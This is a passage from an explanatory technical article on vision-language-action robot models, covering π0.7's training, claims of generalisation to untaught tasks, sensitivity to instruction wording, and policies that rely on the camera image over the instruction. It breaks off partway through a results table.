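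A^τ = τ · A + (1 − τ) · ε

The number τ lies between 0, which gives pure noise, and 1, which gives the demonstration. For camera images I and instruction ℓ, the loss is

L = ‖ v(I, ℓ, A^τ, τ) − (A − ε) ‖²

where v is the network's prediction. This trains the network to take a partly random chunk and predict the direction and distance from the noise to what the demonstrator did.

Suppose the demonstrator moved the gripper 4 cm to the right and the random number is −2. With τ at 0.5, the network receives 1, the midpoint between the two, and should predict 6, the distance from −2 to 4. When the robot is running, there is no demonstration, so the expert starts from a new random number and takes several small steps in the direction it predicts. π0.7 uses five steps, so if it started at −2 and predicted 6 each time, it would move by 1.2 per step and finish at 4.

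Flow matching helps when there is more than one good movement. Suppose half the demonstrators reached round the left of a jug and half round the right. A network trained to predict one path with the smallest squared error would predict the average, which goes straight into the jug. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left path and others to the right. RT-2's tokens can also represent both paths, but they round the movements, and the model has to produce the tokens one at a time.

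### How robot training erases what the backbone learned

Pretraining may have taught the backbone what a courgette is, but the loss used in robot training measures only movements. If the demonstrations contain no courgettes, training can change the weights that this knowledge depends on without raising the loss. A new action expert makes this worse. Its weights start out random, so the corrections passed back from it to the backbone are initially of little use.

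In the preprint *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), Lin and colleagues measured the damage by removing the backbone from trained policies and testing it on questions about images. The scores shown here are percentages from three of the tests.

| Training of the backbone | GQA | RealWorldQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robot training | 31.7 | 24 | 24 |
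| Robot data only | 0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot data and image-and-text data | 57.7 | 39 | 49 |
| Robot data and data from other robots | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot data and all the useful additions | 58.0 | 47 | 63 |

The backbone trained on robot data alone could no longer produce language. SEED-Bench is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 3% therefore means the model no longer gives usable answers, though it may still recognise some of what is in the pictures. Similarly, some of the rise above the original scores probably comes from practice at answering questions.

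The usual remedy is co-training, which mixes the robot data with other data that exercise the backbone's older abilities. RT-2 did this with web data. Lin and colleagues tested it on a much larger scale, training 89 policies and running them 58,000 times in simulation and 2,835 times on real robots. Image-and-text data, written descriptions of robot and human videos, and demonstrations from other robots all helped with unseen tasks, changes in appearance and following instructions. None made a statistically significant difference on tasks the policies had trained on, so a developer who tested only those tasks wouldn't notice which abilities the robot had lost without co-training.

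The policy trained on all the useful kinds of data succeeded on 72.6% of attempts at unseen simulated tasks. Lin and colleagues call this a 36.4% improvement over robot data alone, but don't specify whether they mean percentage points. If they do, the policy trained on robot data alone succeeded on about 36% of attempts; if they don't, it succeeded on about 53%. In instruction-following tests on real robots, the policy trained on the combined data completed 69.4% of the work on average.

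The robot seems to have improved only partly because the backbone kept its ability to answer questions. In the fourth row of the table, data from other robots left the backbone unable to answer, yet the policy still became better at unseen tasks and at following instructions. The question-answering scores are therefore a good sign of forgetting, but they don't reliably predict how well the robot will generalise.

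Lin and colleagues settled on a mixture of nine parts robot data to one part image-and-text data. A larger share of image-and-text data made the policy worse at the tasks it was trained on, while too small a share reduced the benefit for new tasks.

Physical Intelligence adds a second remedy, which it calls knowledge insulation. During training, an error at the output normally produces a gradient, a signal that passes back through the network and determines how each weight should change. In π0.7, gradients from the action expert stop before they reach the backbone, so the expert's errors don't change the backbone's weights. The expert can still use everything the backbone computes.

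The backbone still has to learn something about movement, or its activations might be of little use to the expert. It is therefore trained to predict the same action chunks as compressed tokens, using the ordinary loss for predicting text. Ai and colleagues describe this loss as comparatively stable, but it still changes the backbone's weights, so insulation doesn't rule out forgetting. π0.7 is also trained on questions about images and on plain text.

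Lin and colleagues' results raise some doubt about the action tokens. In their experiments, adding the same kind of token brought no significant benefit and made policies worse at unseen tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that the tokens train the backbone to focus on exact movements at the expense of more general features. But the results improved when the tokens also came from other robots, so the method may need more data than they had. They also used the tokens as an extra training task, whereas in π0.7 the tokens replace the action expert's gradients. Both results could be right, and comparing the two methods directly on the same data would help to find out.

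### A prompt that also describes how

Most VLAs receive only a short instruction with each demonstration. The instruction leaves out a lot, since two people told to fold a shirt may do it at different speeds, in different ways and with different results. Ai and colleagues therefore added more information to π0.7's prompt.

Some of the controller's input is text describing the next step. For "clean the kitchen", the current subtask might be "open the fridge door". A person can supply these subtasks, or a second model with the same architecture can generate them. This restores some of SayCan's readable planning without limiting the action expert to a fixed list of skills. Written steps probably help most with long tasks. Lin and colleagues found that having policies write descriptions before acting didn't help in simulated tasks with clear, immediate goals.

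The prompt can also include subgoal images, which show what each camera should see a few seconds later if the subtask goes well. An image can show how to grip the handle, which the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out. An image model with 14 billion weights generates these images and replaces them every four seconds, or sooner if the subtask changes. The policy then mainly has to work out which movements lead from the current view to the one in the image. If the image is wrong, the policy may aim for the wrong result.

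The last addition is a set of labels for how the demonstration went:

- Speed is the length of the whole episode, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps.
- Quality is a score from 1 to 5.
- Mistake records whether the robot did something wrong in that part of the episode, such as missing an object it tried to grasp.

During training, the labels in the prompt describe what happened in each episode, including failed attempts. In use, the operator always asks for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about the fastest 15% of episodes reached. Training also randomly leaves out parts of the prompt, so the policy can work without them.

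### Learning from bad demonstrations

Without labels, a policy learns to imitate the whole mixture of demonstrations. If m stands for the labels, o for the observation and ℓ for the instruction, that mixture is

π(a | o, ℓ) = Σₘ p(m | o, ℓ) · π(a | o, ℓ, m)

Suppose 30% of the shirt-folding demonstrations are neat and 70% are sloppy. A policy that imitates them perfectly will fold sloppily 70% of the time. If the policy also receives labels marking each demonstration as neat or sloppy, it can learn the two ways of folding separately, and the operator can ask for the neat one. The sloppy demonstrations are still useful because they show how cloth moves and what to do with a shirt in an awkward position.

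Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed and made four training sets: the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. On each set, they trained two models from scratch, one with the labels and one without. The larger sets had lower average quality. The models without labels could get worse with more data, while the models with labels kept improving.

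Both models in each pair had the same demonstrations, so the difference between them comes from the labels. This is good evidence that the labels help, but it covers only one task. In a separate comparison on making espresso, building boxes and two laundry tasks, π0.7 also did better with labels than without, especially in successes per hour.

The method depends on the labels reflecting what the demonstrator did. If most of the episodes scored five involved shirts that were easy to fold, asking for a five would do little to help the policy fold a difficult one. Ai and colleagues object that filtering out poor demonstrations is laborious, but their own method also needed people to score episodes for quality and mark mistakes by hand.

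## What robots do when asked for tasks they were not taught

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence reported that π0.7 could do household tasks that nobody had set out to teach it. The company designed, ran and scored the tests itself, and it presented many of the results only in bar charts without exact numbers.

### New rooms and short new tasks

Ai and colleagues tested the robot in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data. They gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions, which involved tidying things away, using the furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than the earlier models π0.5 and π0.6. A robot that follows four out of five instructions scores 80%, even if it doesn't finish the job.

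The researchers also tried harder wording, with objects on an office desk. All three models could follow "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did much better than the others when told to pick up the object "I would use to eat soup". It did better still with subgoal images. The image generator had learned from many web images, so it could presumably draw a gripper holding a spoon even if the policy didn't connect spoons with soup.

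The company had collected no robot data for another group of tasks, which included pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan. π0.7 could do them from a single instruction, and subgoal images made little difference.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that hadn't done them before. A 60% to 80% success rate is high for untaught tasks, but it means that failures rise from less than 10% of attempts to between 20% and 40%. The company also chose the tasks, and a robot's owner might ask for harder ones.

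### Coaching a robot through a long task

π0.7 couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone simply asked it to. Tasks like this have several stages and can take up to five minutes. It could do the task when a person talked it through the steps, such as "open the air fryer with the left hand" and "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand". Coaching also helped it to empty an air fryer and to toast a bagel, which meant opening the oven, turning the knob and fetching a plate from a cupboard. The company's earlier models did very poorly on all three tasks because they generally couldn't follow the coach.

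The person supplies the plan, as the language model did in SayCan, and the robot only has to carry out one short instruction at a time.

Ai and colleagues then replaced the coach with a second model, trained on the recorded instructions, that issues the next step based on the scene. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as with a live coach. Nobody had to operate the arms to collect the extra data, which saved time because guiding a robot by remote control is slow. After this training, though, the system had been taught the order of the steps, and only the movements were still untaught.

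### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

π0.7 learned to fold laundry mostly from demonstrations on small, light robots with two arms. The company then asked it to fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. The training data contained no folding with these arms. They did contain other UR5e tasks, such as putting a pouch into a backpack, so what was new was the combination of task and robot.

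π0.7 couldn't just replay the movements it had learned. On the small robots, people usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table and lift it. With the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better.

For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced robot operators to fold a shirt by controlling the same arms remotely. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

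| | Average progress through the task | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The human success rate can't be quite right if there were 30 attempts, because 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%. The difference hardly matters, since 30 attempts are too few to distinguish 80% from 81%.

The operators were working with heavy arms that the company itself describes as hard to control precisely. A person folding shirts by hand would almost never fail, so this doesn't show that the robot folds them as well as a person can. The comparison is still useful to the company because those operators would otherwise have to record the demonstrations.

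Transfer was harder between robots that differed more. All three models could set a table with a robot that hadn't done so in training, when several other kinds of robot had. π0.5 did very badly at packing a pouch into a backpack when all the demonstrations came from the much larger UR5e. Only π0.7 did well at putting shirts in a bag with a single UR5e arm when the demonstrations came from a small two-armed robot.

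### What varied data contribute

Ai and colleagues also looked at why π0.7 could do new tasks. They trained one version without the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. They tested both on some of the short untaught tasks, and the version without the most varied data did much worse on all of them. Both versions had the same amount of data, so the difference must come from what the data contained.

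*Super-NaturalInstructions* similarly found that new tasks help a language model more than extra examples of old ones. Variety may help a robot because practising many tasks teaches it skills general enough to use anywhere, or simply because a varied collection is more likely to include something close to the test. A thousand different household jobs, unlike a thousand recordings of shirt-folding, probably include a few that involve pressing something down, as the French press task does. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but they lead to different expectations for a task unlike any in the data.

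*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a July report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a much larger collection. People used hand-held grippers with cameras to record over 100,000 hours of work in homes, offices and factories, and outdoors, without a robot present. A vision-language model labelled short clips by describing what had changed in the scene. Xiaomi then trained the robot-control model on a further 10,000 hours of data, mostly from robots, to adapt it to robot bodies and ordinary commands.

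Xiaomi took about 20,000 of these hours and trained the same model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of them. Each increase in data made the model better at predicting movements in recordings it hadn't trained on. With the two smaller sets, the errors began to rise again partway through training, which is a sign of memorising. Making the model larger helped less than adding data. The company also reports that models with better pretraining later succeeded more often in unfamiliar rooms.

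More hours of recording usually include more places and tasks, so Xiaomi's experiment doesn't separate quantity from variety as well as π0.7's does. Xiaomi also reports that, after fine-tuning on an average of less than ten hours of data per task, its model succeeded on 75% of attempts at four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for a rival model, π0.5. These figures measure how quickly the model learns a task from demonstrations, not whether it can do a task without them.

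### The air-fryer dispute

Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer has become the best-known example of what π0.7 can do, but the task may be less new to the model than it looks. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence found two training episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with some clips from DROID, an open collection of robot data. In the DROID clips, a different robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which covers most of the steps in the sweet potato task.

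Physical Intelligence calls these episodes "quite different" from what its own robot did, but Ai and colleagues accept the general point. They didn't deliberately collect data for the new tasks, but their dataset is so large that it may include a related skill under another label or as part of another job. They say this makes it difficult to establish which tasks are truly new, and that the model may be "remixing" what it has learned. They reply that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation. Either way, users benefit if they can ask for a task instead of collecting data for it.

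A test of whether π0.7 can combine learned steps allows those steps to appear in its training data, but here one of them, opening the drawer and putting something in, was close to the whole task. The main new elements were the robot, the object and the kitchen. The coach also supplied the order of the steps, so the test gives little evidence about whether π0.7 can combine steps by itself. It is better evidence that π0.7 can carry out short instructions on an appliance that rarely appeared in its data, which is still useful.

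I would not expect the practical reply to satisfy an owner with a waffle iron.

If the robot's success depends on similar clips in its training data, the owner can't inspect the dataset to check for them. The company could find out how much those clips mattered by removing them, retraining the model and repeating the test.

### Tests with known training data

Academic researchers can avoid this dispute by controlling what the robot learns from. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced AGNOSTOS, a simulated benchmark in which models train on 18 tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each, and then attempt 23 others. Thirteen of these share a type of object or movement with the training tasks, and the other ten share neither.

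No existing model generalised effectively to new tasks, including π0, the first in Physical Intelligence's series. Zhou and colleagues did better with a method that trains no robot policy, but it improved on π0 by only 6.0%. The method describes demonstrations of the most similar training tasks as text, with numbers for the positions of the objects and the gripper, and prompts an ordinary language model to write the movements for the new task.

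This doesn't contradict the results for π0.7, which is three versions newer and learned from far more varied data. Fine-tuning on 18 simulated tasks may also have erased some of what the older models had learned. Long new tasks remain hard in more recent work. *Zero-WAM* (2026) trained models on 43 simulated tasks and tested them on seven others, and only its own method ever stacked three blocks. According to *MotorMind* (2026), the range of movements in their training data still limits robot policies, and a new task or robot often requires new demonstrations.

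*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, October 2026) tested recombination more directly, using cubes and plates in four colours. The researchers fine-tuned VLAs on demonstrations of putting each cube on the plate of the same colour, then asked for the 12 other pairings. In a harder version, the robot also had to press a coloured button. The table shows percentage success rates in simulation after ordinary fine-tuning and after the researchers' own method, CRAFT.

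| Model | Demonstrated pairs | New pairs | New pairs, CRAFT | New combinations with button | With button, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100.0 | 8.4 | 84.2 | 0.7 | 62.6 |
| π0 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 0.3 | 40.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8 | 1.1 | 72.1 | 1.1 | 31.9 |

On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at demonstrated pairs after either ordinary fine-tuning or CRAFT. On new pairs, it succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts after ordinary fine-tuning and 43 of 60 after CRAFT. In one failure, the robot was told to put the blue cube on the green plate but put it on the blue plate.

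The demonstrations allowed this mistake because "put the cube on the matching plate" fits all of them. Redhardt and colleagues found the same problem in their artificial tasks, where networks couldn't learn parts that always appeared together.

CRAFT adds training examples that break up the pairs. It takes an image from a demonstration with the yellow cube and the yellow plate, and changes the instruction to ask for the green plate. Nobody demonstrated that task, so CRAFT uses the movement from a second demonstration, in which someone did use the green plate. That movement wouldn't fit the original image, so the network represents the skill it needs separately from the scene in front of it. Training combines the skill representation from the changed instruction with the scene representation from the second demonstration, and teaches the network to predict the second demonstration's movement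 from the two together.

The method works only when the steps come in a fixed order and the demonstrations include every skill. But it shows that the original demonstrations contained enough information for most of the new pairs, and ordinary fine-tuning didn't use it.

Yang and colleagues also tried something similar to coaching, training the models on the separate steps and then having them carry out the required steps one after another. π0.5 reached only 25.7% on new pairs, and the other two models about 13%. Coaching therefore probably works for π0.7 because its training was broad, and it may not help a robot fine-tuned on a handful of tasks.

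### Showing the robot instead of telling it

GEN-1.5, a model Generalist AI announced in August 2026, can take a demonstration in place of an instruction. Someone records a demonstration of the task lasting 3 to 12 seconds, for example with hand-held grippers, and adds it to the model's input. The robot then attempts the task immediately. This is in-context learning with a recording instead of written examples.

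Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% after one demonstration, across ten tasks such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After ten weight updates on five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. Both figures come from the company, which notes that the tasks are short and simple and that skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

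These figures aren't directly comparable with the 60% to 80% for π0.7, because a demonstration shows the robot how to move as well as what to achieve, while a spoken instruction leaves it to work out the movement. Some tasks, such as pressing two Lego bricks together, are much easier to show than to describe. But a demonstration can leave the goal unclear. After fine-tuning on putting one block into one bowl, the model sometimes sorted several blocks by colour. Generalist AI presents this as a sign of physical common sense, but someone who only wanted the blocks put away might consider it a mistake.

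The ten updates changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%. The company takes this as a sign that the updates mostly rearranged knowledge the model already had. LIMA made a similar claim about language models. But a small change in the weights can change behaviour a lot, so the percentage alone is weak evidence.

Generalist AI made some effort to check whether its examples were new. After demonstrations that used only a brush, its robot used a dustpan to lift a block into a bowl. The company searched the descriptions of about 1.9 million training scenes and found nothing very similar. A search like this can miss a movement that nobody described, but it is better evidence than knowing that nobody collected such data on purpose.

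Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (October 2026) makes an even bolder claim with less evidence. It reports that the company's model can perform tasks it was not taught, on robots it was not trained to control. The company supports this with recordings, some of which it labels as hand-picked. The recordings show that a robot completed a task at least once, but not how often it would fail.

### How much the wording matters

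People who ask a robot for something new also use their own words, and the wording alone can determine whether the robot succeeds. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) used simulation to compare instructions that differed by a single edit.

| Model | Instruction | Success | Changed instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
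| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | The same, without "purple" | 8% |

Watts and Cui searched for large differences, so these are extreme cases. But with at least 50 runs for each phrase, the differences are far too large to be chance. They appeared even though this version of π0 had been trained on reworded instructions to make it less sensitive to wording.

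They then had a model propose dozens of phrases for each task and tried them in simulation to find the best wording. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that involved an unfamiliar noun than on tasks whose nouns were all in its training data. With the best wording, the gap shrank to 3 points. Much of π0's apparent inability to handle new objects was therefore a failure to respond to the words for them. This may not hold for new movements, because every task involved picking something up and putting it somewhere. A robot's owner also can't test dozens of phrases before each request.

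One remedy is to have a language model rewrite the request once, before the robot starts to move. The rewriter follows 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never changing it to "dish", which another model drew up from phrases that had already been scored. On 12 tasks that weren't used to write the rules, this raised π0's success rate with reworded instructions by 16% to 27% in relative terms, without retraining.

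When a robot fails to follow a new instruction, the fault may lie in the part of the network that produces its movements. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran a policy on an instruction and on a paraphrase of it, and replaced one internal feature during the paraphrased run. Success rose from 60% to 96%. The paper concludes that the language part of the network had kept the right information but the action part misused it.

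Typical losses are smaller than the extreme cases but still serious. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrasing the instructions lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of about 19 percentage points with one arm and 24 with two. The two-armed robot succeeded less often to begin with, so its drop was a relative loss of about 64%. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) warns that a single score for language robustness would depend on how the testers changed the instructions. It also finds that the models that handle visual changes best don't necessarily handle new wording best.

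A policy can lose little when an instruction is reworded because it ignores the instruction. An older type of policy called ACT lost less than one point to paraphrasing in *Colosseum V2*, which suggests that it does this. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *LIBERO-Plus* that VLAs were largely insensitive to changes in language because they tended to disregard it. Watts and Cui saw signs of this in π0.5. Convoluted wording cut its success from 97% to 47% on tasks from its fine-tuning, but only from 52% to 48% on other tasks, where the policy may have been making little use of the instruction even before it was reworded.

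## When a robot acts on what it sees and ignores what it is told

A robot can carry out an instruction correctly without using it. People usually collect robot data by setting up a scene and demonstrating one task in it many times, so a cabinet nearly always appears with the instruction "open the cabinet" and a bottle with "pick up the bottle". A policy trained on these recordings can predict the movement from the camera images alone. Researchers call this a vision shortcut, and it goes unnoticed until somebody asks for a different task in a familiar scene.

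### How habit outweighs the instruction

*LangForce* and Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, both describe the problem with Bayes' rule, which splits the policy into two parts:

π(a | o, ℓ) ∝ p(a | o) · p(ℓ | a, o)

Here a is the action, o the observation and ℓ the instruction. The visual prior, p(a | o), is the probability of each action in this scene before anyone gives an instruction. The language term, p(ℓ | a, o), measures how well the instruction fits the action. The policy is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1.

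Suppose a carrot and a sponge lie on a worktop, and 95% of the demonstrations in this kitchen pick up the carrot. Someone now says "pick up the sponge". With invented numbers, a weak and a strong language term lead to different actions:

| Action | Visual prior | Weak language term | Resulting probability | Strong language term | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the carrot | 0.95 | 0.2 | 86% | 0.01 | 17% |
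| Pick up the sponge | 0.05 | 0.6 | 14% | 0.9 | 83% |

In the weak case, the language term favours the sponge by 3 to 1, but the prior favours the carrot by 19 to 1, so the robot will usually pick up the carrot. This will be true unless the language term favours the sponge by more than 19 to 1.

Ordinary training gives the network little reason to learn such a strong language term. *LangForce* explains this with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

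I(ℓ; a | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | a, o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

H(ℓ | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If four tasks are equally common in a scene, it is 2 bits. If the scene always comes with the same task, it is zero, so the instruction can't add any information about the action beyond what the image provides. *LangForce* concludes that standard imitation can't teach a policy to depend on the instruction in such data. This is a little too strong for a policy that was pretrained or also trained in scenes with several tasks, because what it learned from that training may carry over. But single-task scenes give it no practice at choosing between instructions.

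The network receives much more visual data than text, which makes the imbalance worse. A demonstration can contain hundreds of images but usually has one instruction, and the network typically receives hundreds of image tokens or more alongside a few dozen text tokens.

### Taking the instruction away

In *LangForce*, a policy trained without instructions did nearly as well on 24 tasks as one trained with them. The same researchers repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated household tasks. Each scene has one task in the benchmark's Spatial, Object and Long parts, while ten tasks share a scene in the fourth part, Goal. In a related experiment, Fang and colleagues tested π0.5, which had been trained with instructions, with the instruction left blank. The table shows percentage success rates from both experiments.

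| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LangForce*'s baseline, with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| The same design, trained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| π0.5, with instructions | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, with a blank instruction in the test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |

On Goal, both policies without instructions succeed about one time in ten, as we would expect if they picked one of the ten tasks at random. On the other three parts, the image is usually enough to identify the task.

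The models differ in how much they depend on the instruction. Averaged over the four parts, a blank instruction lowered the success rate of π0.5 from 96.9% to 51.7% and of OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, from 97.1% to 69.1%. π0's rate fell much further, from 94.2% to 18.5%. Some of these losses may occur because a blank instruction is unlike anything in the training data.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot made almost the same movements as before. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because carrying on with the usual job isn't an absurd response to gibberish. They also kept the original instruction but replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing and put nothing in its place, the robot reached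 for where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air.

In those cases the robot ignored much of the image as well as the instruction. It had learned a movement that suited the general layout and repeated it even when the object was missing. A robot can still score high on LIBERO this way because the test uses the same instructions, objects and goals as the training, and only slightly changes where the objects start.

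### Asking for something else

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF (CF for "counterfactual"), a benchmark that pairs LIBERO's scenes with different instructions. Its 50 tasks include picking up objects that were only part of the background in training, longer tasks with new targets, and tasks with objects that didn't appear in the policy's fine-tuning.

They measure the grounding rate, which is the share of runs in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, and the success rate, which is the share in which the robot completes the instructed task. They also score each run against the scene's original task to see how often the robot does that task instead. The figures are percentages averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

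| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the old task's object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% on LIBERO to 13.2% on LIBERO-CF. This drop may exaggerate how much the model ignores language, because some of the new tasks might also need movements it never learned. But missing motor skills can't explain the roughly 61% of runs (last column) in which π0.5 competently did a task nobody had asked for.

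Fang and colleagues then removed the old task's object from 15 of the test scenes and gave the models the same new instructions. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so the familiar object had been making it fail at tasks it could do. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 1.1% to 14.4%, so it rarely carried out the instructions even without that object.

*LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment with simple directions, such as moving up or down. A small VLA moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases when the image matched the instruction. This fell to 63% without an image, where chance is 50%, and to 35% with an image from a demonstration of the opposite movement. With the mismatched image, the policy therefore went against the instruction more often than chance, though it didn't always follow the image.

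Robots of this type can respond to instructions when the scene alone does not identify the task. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested a modified π0.5 on reworded instructions for the ten Goal tasks, which share a scene. When the researchers gave its backbone the instruction for a different task, success at the original task fell from 75.59% to 2.88%. The policy had learned to use the instruction because the shared scene made it necessary in training.

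Choosing among ten practised tasks is much easier than following a new instruction. *APT* reports that π0.5 scored 0% on Goal when *LIBERO-PRO* changed the object named in the instruction to another object in the same scene. It argues that most VLAs treat instructions as labels for tasks, without working out what the words refer to. These labels must be fairly flexible, since π0.5 copes with most paraphrases of the Goal instructions, but a model can recognise a reworded version of a familiar task without being able to work out an unfamiliar one.

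### What happens inside the network

Success rates don't distinguish a policy that fails to register an instruction from one that registers it and acts on habit anyway. In the October 2026 preprint *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi looked inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 after both had been fine-tuned on ten long LIBERO tasks. They took 10,000 moments from demonstrations and changed the instructions in five ways: using synonyms or more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming an absent object, and deleting the instruction.

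Activation patching can identify which layers carry the instruction's influence. Researchers run the network twice on the same images, first with the correct instruction, which might mention the left plate, and then with an altered one that mentions the right plate. They then repeat the second run with one layer's activations copied from the first. If this changes the error in the predicted movement a lot, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the action. Because the method needs a separate run for every layer, Wulff and Cangelosi relied mainly on a faster approximation called attribution patching and used activation patching to check some of the layers.

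Both models reacted strongly to deleted instructions and especially to reversed directions. They reacted much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, even though a synonym leaves the task unchanged and an absent object makes it impossible.

The evidence about which layers of π0.5 matter is weaker. The two methods' results were closely correlated for GR00T (0.946) but barely correlated for π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects with opposite signs.

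Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that they compared every prediction with the original demonstration, even when the altered instruction called for a different movement. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", both a policy that correctly moves right and one that moves somewhere useless depart from the demonstration. The experiment therefore measures whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly.

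According to Wulff and Cangelosi, earlier research by Grant and colleagues found that fine-tuned VLAs were effectively vision-only. When the instruction was empty, restoring the activations from the images recovered nearly the same behaviour. Both findings can be true if the words change the network's calculations, but too little to alter which task the robot does. In the carrot example, a weak language term changes the probabilities, but the robot still usually picks up the carrot.

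### Strengthening the instruction's effect

If the instruction already pushes the policy the right way, but too weakly, engineers can amplify the push while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues do this with counterfactual action guidance. They compute one movement with the instruction and one without it, and then calculate

a_CAG = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

The number ω sets how strongly the instruction affects the robot. At 0 the instruction has no effect, and at 1 the robot behaves like the ordinary policy. Suppose the carrot is on the right and the sponge is on the left. Without an instruction, the policy would move the gripper 4 cm to the right. With "pick up the sponge", it would move the gripper 1 cm to the right. The instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the left, but the gripper still moves away from the sponge.

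With ω at 1.5, the shift becomes 4.5 cm and the gripper moves 0.5 cm to the left. With ω at 3, the gripper moves 5 cm to the left. A high ω can make the movement less accurate, because the formula extends the difference whether or not the arm ends up somewhere useful. Fang and colleagues chose 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on images.

The movement without an instruction can come from the same VLA with the instruction left blank, or from a second network trained only on images and movements. On LIBERO-CF, the first version raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%, and the second raised it to 21.7%. The second also reduced how often the robot did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, though the robot still did the old task more often than the new one. On real robots, the second version raised average success by 17.2 percentage points. This version needs nearly twice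 the memory and takes about 133 milliseconds per action chunk instead of 80.

This method can't supply a skill that the policy lacks, but more demonstrations can. Fang and colleagues tried combining the method with extra demonstrations on a real robot. They gave the π0.5 policy 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and zero, one or two of each alternative task. The table shows their total results on four alternative tasks, with ten attempts at each.

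| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| One | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Two | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative helped more than guidance alone. This fits the idea that scenes with only one task cause much of the problem, though the extra demonstrations also taught the robot the movements.

*LangForce* instead changes the training, rewarding the network when its representation of the action makes the instruction easier to infer than the image alone does. This raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that look different from the training recordings.

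### Learning to move before learning to listen

*APT* explains the problem differently. A VLA's action expert normally starts with random weights and has to learn how to move and how to follow instructions at the same time. Since most of the training movements can be predicted from the images, it learns to rely on them and ignore the instructions. *APT* therefore first trains the expert on images and movements without instructions, keeping the backbone frozen, and adds the instructions in a second stage.

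The argument for strengthening the visual prior, even though that prior is the problem, is that an expert that can already move has less to learn in the second stage, so training can concentrate on matching movements to instructions. *APT* compares the results on *LIBERO-PRO*, in percentages averaged over the four parts of LIBERO.

| Method | Same instruction, objects swapped | New object in the instruction | Overall |
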